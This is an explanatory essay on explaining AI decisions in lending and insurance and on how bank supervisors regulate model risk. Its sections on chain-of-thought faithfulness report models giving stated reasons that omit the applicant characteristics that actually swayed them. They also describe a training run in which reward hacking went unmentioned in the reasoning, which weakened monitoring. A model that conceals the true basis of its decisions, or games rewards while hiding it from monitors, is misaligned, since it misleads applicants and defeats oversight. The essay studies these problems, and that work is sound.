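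But the paragraph is another output, not a record of how the model reached the first one. A language model generates text one short piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. To answer the lender's question, it continues a text that now contains the application, the refusal and the question. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer accurately describes the calculation that produced "refuse". It might, but researchers have to test whether it does.

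Many recent models, called *reasoning models*, write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this text, the *chain of thought*, can affect the decision, because the model computes its answer partly from it. But the model also computes its answer from the application, so a name or an address there can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

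### Planting a hint

The usual test adds something to the input that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes, the tester checks whether the stated reasons mention the addition. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints at an answer. One kind of hint presented an answer as the user's own suggestion, and another put it in metadata. Only the cases in which the hint changed the answer count:

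$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

A model's acknowledgment rate is the share of the answers changed by a hint in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. An earlier study with the same kinds of hints found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the later study, users' suggestions were among the hints that models acknowledged least, at 53.9%. An official who types "I think we should refuse this one" into a case file gives a model this kind of hint.

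The exact rates deserve little weight. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two models' rates may come from the classifier.

Test results also depend on whether the tester reads the model's written reasoning or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the two separately in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study searched for keywords, so a mention is not necessarily an acknowledgment that the hint had any effect. An applicant usually sees only the answer, so a lender that stores the reasoning may hold evidence about a refusal that the applicant does not have.

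Planted hints are artificial, and models do better on ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These rates can't be compared with Young's, which cover only cases where a hint had already changed the answer, but they suggest that such obvious contradictions are rare in reasoning models.

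### Loans, jobs and university places

A preference about applicants is harder to spot than a contradiction, because each decision looks sensible on its own. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers. Another language model wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion. The effect size was the difference between the two versions' approval rates. The researchers called an effect unmentioned if it was statistically significant and the model's reasoning mentioned the characteristic in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions got different decisions.

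Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The reason it gave for the refusal was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem. The reason it gave for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation included religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 93 more approvals. It cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between versions.

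Debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, and a lender that relied on the model's reasoning would cite it in the refusal notice. The notice would be right that the applicant had the debt. But the other version of the application was approved with the same debt, and US rules require a notice to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Five of the seven models had unmentioned gender effects in lending and five in hiring, all in favour of women. The effects of race and ethnicity all favoured minorities. Most effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not, but a US lender can't defend treating applicants differently by sex by arguing that women benefit.

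The researchers also checked their method on a model that they had instructed to be biased. The method found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and it correctly set aside all of those the model stated openly. But the method can find only characteristics that a language model proposes for testing, and the loan and university files were synthetic. Some rewritten files may also have differed in more than the intended respect, even though a quality check had removed 42% of the candidate characteristics.

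The study counted a characteristic as mentioned even if the reasoning dismissed it, which makes models look more open than they are. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' backgrounds, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, such a statement is worse than not mentioning the background, because a regulator who believed the statement might stop investigating.

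### Supplying what the applicant lacked

Employers often explain a rejection by what a candidate lacks, such as experience in managing people. One can test this kind of reason by adding the missing fact to the file and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this test to six fairly small open models answering quiz questions, where the "candidates" were mostly films and people with short written profiles. The models chose an answer and named something missing from a rival's profile.

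About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained the information listed as missing. Anyone with the profile can check this without running the model, so a specific reason is useful to rejected applicants even when it is wrong.

For the true complaints, Rastogi inserted a sentence supplying the missing fact and, in a separate test, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In the main run with three models, the relevant sentence had more effect. Among the questions where only one of the two sentences moved the choice to the rival, the relevant sentence did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The result was not reproduced in a run with three other models or in a run that offered six options instead of four.

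The clearest finding was that an irrelevant sentence shifted the model's choice more when Rastogi added it to the profile criticized in the model's output than when Rastogi added it to another. So if a recruiter adds management experience to a rejected file and the model then accepts the candidate, the recruiter can't be sure that the experience made the difference. The recruiter also needs to test a version of the file with an irrelevant addition, for comparison.

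### Correct reasons that leave the person refused

In another common arrangement, fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the letter explaining it. The true reasons are then known exactly, which makes errors in the explanation easier to measure. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* used seven such rule systems, taken from software access control and from US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid.

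One family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Given the application and the rules, the language model Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit. This reason was accurate and cited the right regulation, but it left out the home, so the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets and applied again.

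The study calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval. If $C$ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, and each $R$ is a set of facts sufficient for refusal, the condition is

$$C \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R$$

The explanation must cite at least one fact from every independent reason. Here the reasons were {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cited only assets failed. The phone lender's applicant was in a better position because any one of three changes would have been enough.

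The study scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models. On refusals with several reasons, larger models did much better:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Even the commercial models fell to an average of 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. The measure is also generous, because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the letter doesn't suggest it. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, following their advice as written led to approval in only 8% to 56% of cases.

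Checking whether an explanation is true does little to show whether acting on it could lead to approval. Three language models acting as reviewers rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings were little better than chance at separating explanations that could lead to approval from the rest. When the reviewers were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one ranked a good explanation above a bad one 97% of the time. An agency that audits its letters should therefore check whether acting on the reasons would work, as well as whether they are true.

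The most effective remedy was to compute every reason from the rules and give the list to the language model. Three small models then wrote recourse-valid explanations 95% of the time on average. Asking the models for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%. Asking them what the person should change made almost no difference.

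Without the rules, Gemma-4-31B fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. If a lender gives a language model only the application and the result and asks it to write the refusal letter, the model also lacks the rules, so it will still write a letter but has to guess the reasons.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Developers reward a model for good results, and it may learn *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In October 2026 Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had applied to the model's written reasoning.

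Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of solutions that point to shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the training penalty probably caused the change.

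Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the model was improving.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. A well-meaning lender could cause the same problem. If its compliance staff object whenever the model's reasoning mentions religion, and the lender trains the model to avoid such mentions, they may disappear while religion continues to affect its lending decisions.

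### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also try to examine the model's calculation directly instead of relying on the reasons it gives. The best-known method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen and colleagues. People can rarely interpret the numbers inside a language model, so the method trains a substitute for parts of it. The substitute does approximately the same calculation using *features* that people can often label, such as "mentions debt". For a single input, the method then draws a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the output.

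The contribution of one feature to another is a simple product, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the first feature is on this input, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it influences the second. If a feature for religious affiliation had an activity of 2 and an influence of 0.3 on the output "refuse", it would contribute 0.6 towards a refusal. The 2026 paper traces selected steps of a model's written reasoning and compares the result with the text. In principle, this could show that religion affected a refusal even though the stated reason was debt.

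In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough estimate from early work describes how often specialists found the graphs useful, not how often anyone confirmed that they were complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the main limitations. A graph may cover only part of the mechanism because the substitute model only approximates the original, and researchers have to prune or group the graph's many parts before anyone can read it.

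Rudin's objection to models that imitate a black box therefore also applies here, although this substitute follows the original much more closely than a list of weights does. A path from religion to refusal would be a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one wouldn't show that religion had no effect, since the effect might run through the part that the graph leaves out. Tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Submitting each application twice is an easier and more direct way to test whether religion affects loan decisions.

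### The case for reading the reasons anyway

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. The observers were five other language models. They saw a case and the answer, then predicted the answer to a second case that differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

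$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, in areas such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a stated reason is only a plausible story any good writer could have produced.

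Some explanations did much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations mostly involved characteristics relevant to the task. When the task was predicting income, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 40% more likely, while a change in sex or race made no difference. This is consistent with the lending experiment, because a preference that shifts only two to six decisions in a hundred could easily go unnoticed in a test of overall predictability.

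Written reasoning has also proved useful for catching misconduct. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that a second language model found reward hacking in programming tasks far more effectively by reading the reasoning than by looking at actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, added a reason for confidence in this kind of monitoring, because a model that has trouble shaping its reasoning when instructed will also have trouble keeping something out of it.

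This advantage may not last. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any other current model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that as the underlying models get better at predicting text, they can do more work without writing any reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work partly outside step-by-step written thinking.

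The success with programming may also carry over poorly to lending. A hard programming task can force a model to work in writing, so any plan to cheat has to appear in the text. A model can probably refuse a one-page loan application without any written reasoning, so what it does write may have little to do with its decision.

### What a regulator may infer

If a model's reasoning cites an applicant's religion as a ground for refusal, a regulator has good reason to investigate. The passage may not describe the real cause, but it is easy to submit the application again with the religion changed. If the reasoning doesn't mention religion, the regulator learns almost nothing about whether religion mattered. The Google run suggests that a missing mention is especially weak evidence when the lender has trained the model on what its reasoning may contain, so a regulator should ask about that training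 first.

Some stated reasons imply a prediction that anyone with access to the model can test. "Refused because debt is above 40% of income" implies that the same applicant with a ratio of 35% might well get the loan. The lender can run the application with the lower ratio and, for comparison, with an irrelevant change, repeating both if the model's answers vary between runs. If the model still refuses the loan at 35%, the letter is inadequate, whether because it omits a second independent reason, as with the family's home, or because the stated reason is false.

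A US lender therefore can't meet the notice rules just by copying the language model's explanation. US bank supervisors have left generative AI out of their guidance on models, so the guidance gives banks no method for checking the explanation. If a scorecard or a set of written rules makes the decision instead, the lender can compute the reasons from it and use the language model only to put them into plain words. This avoids much of the difficulty, but somebody still has to check that the letter includes all the reasons.

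## Bank supervision: how much explainability to require

A refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision, but a bank may rely on the same model for a hundred thousand decisions a year, and a fault in it can cost the bank money on many of them. Bank supervisors therefore expect *model risk management*, which means testing, documenting and overseeing the models a bank relies on. Typically, people who didn't build the model check it before the bank uses it, the bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and senior managers have to know the model's limits.

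These rules mainly protect the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". On that definition, wrongly refusing someone a loan counts as model risk only if the bank could lose business, end up in court or damage its reputation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note in a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements that existing guidelines don't explicitly cover what a firm owes the customers its models affect.

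Supervisors can make four mistakes when deciding how much explainability to require. They can ask for so much that banks have to give up useful models. They can ask for the same explanation regardless of who will read it. They can ask for an explanation when the bank needs to run a test or give a justification instead. Or they can ask for so little that a SHAP chart is enough.

### Rules that a deep network cannot meet

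Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many of their provisions depend on it. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers must document a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and independent validators must judge whether its design is sound. The 2011 US guidance also required staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results looked odd.

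According to the paper, these provisions rest on a general requirement that a bank be able to explain how a model arrived at an outcome. Read strictly, this requires full explainability, which a deep neural network can't provide in any useful sense. A computer could log every multiplication, but nobody could tell from the log which combination of inputs led to the refusal.

The strict reading is plausible. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a "black box" which bank staff don't understand well gives no confidence in a bank's credit ratings. The Emirati standards bar a firm from considering a bought-in model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported that they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from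 third parties. Under a rule like the Emirati one, many of them would have had to stop using some of that AI.

A strict rule that somebody must grasp the whole model at once could also exclude models that count as readable, because only very small models would pass. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at a time. The pneumonia model that doctors corrected had 56 graphs. Any doctor could look at the one for asthma, but no doctor could have held them all in mind.

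Risk ratings make the problem worse. Supervisors expect banks to rate each model and to check the riskiest ones most thoroughly, and complexity is one factor that raises the rating. Suppose a bank could use either a scorecard or a deep network to approve the same mortgages. The network's complexity gives it a higher rating, so validators have to examine its logic and assumptions more often and in more depth. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, "somewhat ironically", explainability then matters most for the models that lack it.

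A model that nobody understands deserves more scrutiny. The rating creates an impossible requirement only if that scrutiny has to consist of explaining the model. A bank could instead test the network more often or use it for smaller loans.

Another option is to rate models by the harm they could do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, did this in a framework it issued for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework covers "super intelligence", the US government's name since an executive order of September 2026 for what it previously called artificial intelligence. According to the OCC (2026), a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Robodebt would rate low for complexity and very high for consequences.

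### A waiver for models that predict better

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to keep pursuing explainability. For critical decisions, they suggest that guidelines could require models that are explainable by design, or at least explanation methods that are informative enough. A single method may not be informative enough, so they would consider requiring several. A bank that chooses a complex model over a simple one could have to justify the choice by showing how much better the complex model predicts, including under substantially different conditions, since its advantage may hold only on data similar to its training data.

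Their boldest proposal is a waiver. A supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would have to add safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of what the model produces
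- stricter control of data, and more human oversight
- *circuit breakers*, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model quickly once somebody finds a flaw

The condition about a limited shortfall is the weak point. According to the same paper, explainability is a matter of degree, and there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A bank and its supervisor could argue for months about whether a shortfall is limited, and the bank has better access to the model.

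The safeguards also differ in what they can detect. A circuit breaker might stop a model that suddenly refuses everyone, but it would not detect a model that has deducted five points from applicants with old phones every day since its launch. Repeatability tests would not detect this either, since a bad rule can produce the same result every time.

Human oversight of a model depends on how well the person can check its output. If software estimates the damage to a car from a photograph, a claims adjuster can look at the same photograph and disagree. A loan officer who sees a predicted default risk of 12% has the applicant's file but no independent way to tell whether the figure should be 8%. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put more weight on a firm's overall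 accountability than on having a person in the loop. That seems right where the person can't independently check the model's output.

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. For these models, the paper suggests a different compromise. Supervisors could allow complex models only for some kinds of risk, or set a higher *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. Under the Basel III standards, the floor will eventually be 72.5% of the requirement given by the regulators' standard formula. If the formula gives 100 million and the bank's model gives 60 million, the bank must hold 72.5 million. With a hypothetical floor of 85%, it would have to hold 85 million, so even a badly wrong model could reduce its requirement by no more than 15 million.

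A capital floor limits the damage a model can do without anybody having to understand the model. This works only because the dangerous error is in one direction, towards too little capital. Lending decisions have no equivalent, because a bank that makes its credit model more cautious protects itself against defaults by refusing more people who would have repaid.

### The American, Canadian and insurance texts

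On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank supervisors replaced the guidance they had used since 2011. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A new guideline from OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, takes effect in May 2027. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper in July 2025.

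| | US guidance | Canada's E-23 | IAIS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | Insurers, through their national supervisors |
| Force | No enforceable standards | Supervisory expectations | Advice on applying existing insurance principles |
| Models that people can't follow | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory | Required explainability depends on the use, and black boxes may need alternative controls | Explain outcomes meaningfully, or else add guardrails or oversight, or consider a simpler model |
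| Generative AI | Excluded | Included | Included |

The US text is the least demanding. It never uses the word "explainability" and mentions interpretability once, as an example of something validators might assess. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following the guidance, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had presented as an example seven months earlier. For models whose soundness is hard to evaluate, the handbook had required a judgement on whether they were explainable enough for their purpose.

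The US guidance instead emphasizes *outcomes analysis*, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened. This resembles the argument that hospitals can trust a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that it works, and it is reasonable for many bank models. For example, a bank soon finds out whether a model correctly predicted how many customers would repay early.

For loan refusals, the comparison is incomplete because the bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the model wrongly refuses a whole group of good applicants, the analysis can still look excellent because it includes no repayment outcomes for them. A bank can partly address this by lending to a few people the model would refuse, or by checking how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but the US text doesn't call for either.

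The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC's November framework is mainly meant for them, but it isn't binding either. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of nine factors a bank may consider in classifying a use, along with factors such as how easily the bank could reverse a decision. The summary adds that the technology doesn't change a bank's legal duties, though its opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A bank that refuses credit must still give the applicant specific reasons, regardless of its examiner's view of the model.

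Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, banks must set explainability requirements, which can vary with a model's purpose, autonomy, applicable regulations and effect on customers. Independent reviewers then check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that the guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling approach, so a black-box model can pass review.

Under E-23, a bank can fairly easily approve a model with known weaknesses. It needs either compensating safeguards or a justification from the people involved with the model, including its owners, developers and users, who presumably want it approved. E-23 does not require the model to perform clearly better, as the waiver proposed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would. Much therefore depends on how firmly the independent reviewer and the person who approves the model can say no.

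Canada is stricter than the United States about models bought from vendors. The letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23* reports that several firms asked during the consultation for some allowance for vendors who won't disclose how their models work. OSFI made no exception, leaving banks to deal with any vendor that refuses to provide enough documentation. US regulators accept in their guidance that a bank may never receive a vendor's code or data, but they still expect it to understand how the model works and check its results.

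IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) puts explanation first, at least in principle. It says supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where a model materially affects consumers or the insurer's solvency. It also gives a financial reason: an insurer that doesn't understand its model may unknowingly charge some customers too little to cover their claims.

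The paper then gives insurers three options. They can use only simple models, use complex models with tools such as SHAP or LIME, or keep complex models in the background to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. The last option deserves more attention than it gets, because an insurer that runs a complex model alongside the readable one that sets the premium can see how much accuracy it is giving up. Each case where the two models disagree is also worth reviewing.

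If an insurer can't explain a model well enough, the IAIS expects it to consider other safeguards, or a simpler model if the risk is high. In response to the draft, the insurers' global federation warned that overly prescriptive guidance would quickly become obsolete (GFIA's *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025)). The final text leaves nearly every option open, which gives the federation little reason to worry about this.

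### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

A waiver makes sense only if complex models predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say they can, citing the European Banking Authority, but give no figures for the gain. In a footnote, they mention the view, from a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always be more accurate. They also cite a 2025 paper on credit default that proposes constraining a model's logic during training to make it both easier to interpret and better at predicting.

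Rudin goes further and calls the trade-off a myth for a large class of problems. When the data are a well-prepared table of meaningful facts, such as income, debts and missed payments, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models. Rudin argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple enough for people to read. This isn't guaranteed, and finding a readable model can take more work than training a black box.

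COMPAS is Rudin's main example. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. Using records from Broward County in Florida, Rudin and colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules, and it found one that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

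and no arrest for everybody else. This was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin adds that a long list of inputs gives staff many chances to type something wrongly, and that a prisoner who spots a mistake can hardly prove that it affected the score.

The example is good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula to get predictions of this quality. It is weaker evidence about complex models in general, because COMPAS may not be a very good one. The short list also isn't obviously fair. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for an otherwise identical woman. A readable model lets anyone see this within seconds, but somebody still has to decide whether a court may use such a rule.

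For credit, the best-known comparison of readable and black box models comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Teams were asked to build a black box that predicts whether people will repay a home equity loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team found that deep networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, within the margin of error, so it submitted a readable model instead. *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent*, a 2023 article by Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens, reports a comparison on nearly 100 datasets, in which the two kinds of model were similarly accurate in almost 70% of cases.

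These figures are several years old, and neither comes from a bank's own portfolio. Large lenders have millions of records, and some now use raw payment histories, where a complex model may find patterns that nobody would think to define as variables. The choice of model also did matter in about three in ten of the datasets behind the "almost 70%" figure.

Better data may matter more than a better model. At the German furniture shop that Berg and colleagues studied, digital traces such as device type, combined using only logistic regression, clearly improved on the credit bureau's score. A lender that wants more accuracy could look for similar gains first, but it would then have to justify the new inputs, as the phone penalty illustrates.

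Nobody can settle the dispute for all banks at once, so it seems best to make each bank measure the difference. Rudin suggests two rules, the stricter of which would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well. The milder rule would only require anyone who sells or uses a black box to report how accurate the best readable alternative is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose something close to this when they ask developers to justify complexity. A supervisor that adopted the milder rule would soon have the figures now missing from the debate, as long as banks made an honest effort to build a good readable model and not a deliberately weak one.

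### Weighing a thousand refusals

Suppose a bank tests two models on the records of 100,000 past customers who repaid. The complex model would have refused 4,000 of them and the readable one 5,000. Both would have caught the same number of defaulters. The gap is one percentage point, slightly more than Rudin's team found between methods in the FICO competition. If next year's applicants are similar, a rule requiring the readable model would still deny loans to 1,000 more people who would have repaid them.

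The models probably don't refuse the same people, so the net figure hides a bigger change:

| | Complex model approves | Complex model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model approves | 93,000 | 2,000 |
| Readable model refuses | 3,000 | 2,000 |

With these figures, 3,000 people lose a loan under the rule and 2,000 others gain one. A supervisor would want to know who is in each group. If the 3,000 mostly have short credit histories, the readable model may need another input, which may shrink the gap.

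The supervisor has to weigh the 1,000 refusals against the errors that only readability would expose. Suppose the bank has lent to very few seasonal workers, and those few happened to borrow just before a bad summer and defaulted. Both models learn to refuse anyone with irregular pay. Next year, 3,000 seasonal workers who would repay apply, on top of the 100,000 other good applicants. The test included almost no seasonal workers, so it did not reveal the problem.

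A reviewer of the readable model sees a large deduction for irregular pay and asks what evidence supports it. The bank finds that the evidence is a few loans from one summer, lends to some seasonal workers as a trial, and removes the deduction.

| Good applicants refused | Complex model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| According to the test | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| With the seasonal workers | 7,000 | 8,000 |
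| After the reviewer's correction | 7,000 | 5,000 |

The readable model results in fewer refusals overall, but only because somebody noticed the fault. Finding the fault prevents 3,000 refusals, while using the readable model adds 1,000. The readable model therefore reduces expected refusals if it raises the chance of finding the fault by more than about 33 percentage points.

As defenders of complex models will say, the bank could have changed the pay from regular to irregular in some files and watched the complex model's answer change. That test is easy to run, but somebody has to think of irregular pay first, among hundreds of possible inputs and far more combinations. The researchers on the pneumonia project could have tested asthma in their neural networks at any time, but thought of it only after reading the rule. Reading doesn't guarantee discovery either, since they missed two other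 suspicious patterns.

The comparison also depends on how much harm a fault would do. If it affects 500 people, readability doesn't justify 1,000 refusals, even when the reviewer is certain to find the fault. If it could bring down the bank, or if it excludes an ethnic group from credit, a much smaller chance of finding it is enough to justify them. This is a good argument for setting the requirement separately for each use, as Canada does, but not for a general waiver for whichever model predicts best.

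### One standard for every reader

People need different explanations for different jobs, yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that most existing requirements don't distinguish between senior managers, consumers and supervisors. In the phone lender's case, the refused applicant needs to know that the phone counted against them. The validator needs the formula, the data behind the five points and the results of tests on customers with old and new phones. Board members need to know how many refusals result from the penalty and what the lender's lawyers think of it, but most of them don't need the formula.

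A supervisor that accepts only one kind of explanation will fail either applicants or validators. The EU's top court has already called a formula alone insufficient for applicants, and validators can't do their job with only a plain sentence. The IAIS handles this better than the bank guidelines do. It asks for plain language and perhaps visual aids for consumers, and for much more technical material for auditors and supervisors, including how the insurer collected the data and why it made its technical choices. It also lets insurers keep some things from customers, such as how they detect fraud.

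Tailoring explanations to each audience also carries a risk that the versions will diverge. A lender could tell applicants about income, tell the board about overall accuracy and mention the phone only in an appendix for validators, even though each document would be true. Supervisors could guard against this by sampling refusals and comparing what the customer was told with the validator's file.

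### Asking for an explanation when something else is missing

When supervisors distrust a model, they tend to ask the bank to explain it, even when an explanation couldn't answer their question. The phone formula would satisfy nearly any explainability standard, but the lender would still have to justify the penalty.

Explaining a premium does not by itself justify it, but the IAIS paper conflates the two. It says that by explaining which factors influence a risk score, "insurers can justify premium calculations to customers and regulators". If an insurer charges more in a certain district, naming the district explains the premium. To justify it, the insurer would also have to show that claims are higher there and that the law allows it to charge by district. Elsewhere, the paper correctly distinguishes unlawful discrimination from lawful pricing based on a customer's level of risk.

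The US guidance has a different gap. It defines a model as a *complex* quantitative method, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that divided a year's pay by 26, as the Australian government did, could reasonably conclude that the guidance didn't apply, so nobody would have to validate the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Canada's definition would probably cover that calculation, because it includes methods that rest on "judgmental assumptions". OSFI deliberately kept the definition broad after firms asked for a narrower one.

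The exclusion is understandable, because nobody wants a validation report for every spreadsheet. But it assumes that simple calculations are safe because people can follow them. The US text itself contains a better idea, that even a sound and accurate model can be very risky if the bank misuses it, and this applies to simple calculations too.

### Passing with a SHAP chart

The opposite mistake is to accept any explanation that looks technical. According to the Bank of England's survey, British financial firms use SHAP and other measures of feature importance more than any other explanation method. The IAIS paper gives a sample of what such methods can produce for a customer: "Your premium was influenced primarily by your driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30% and location at 20%.

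It sounds informative. But a SHAP share can raise or lower the premium, and percentages like these leave out which. Suppose the average premium is 500, and the insurer reports each factor's share of the total movement, ignoring plus and minus signs:

| Customer | Driving history | Vehicle | Location | Other | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +80 | −60 | +40 | +20 | 580 |
| B | −80 | −60 | −40 | −20 | 300 |
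| C | +80 | +60 | +40 | +20 | 700 |

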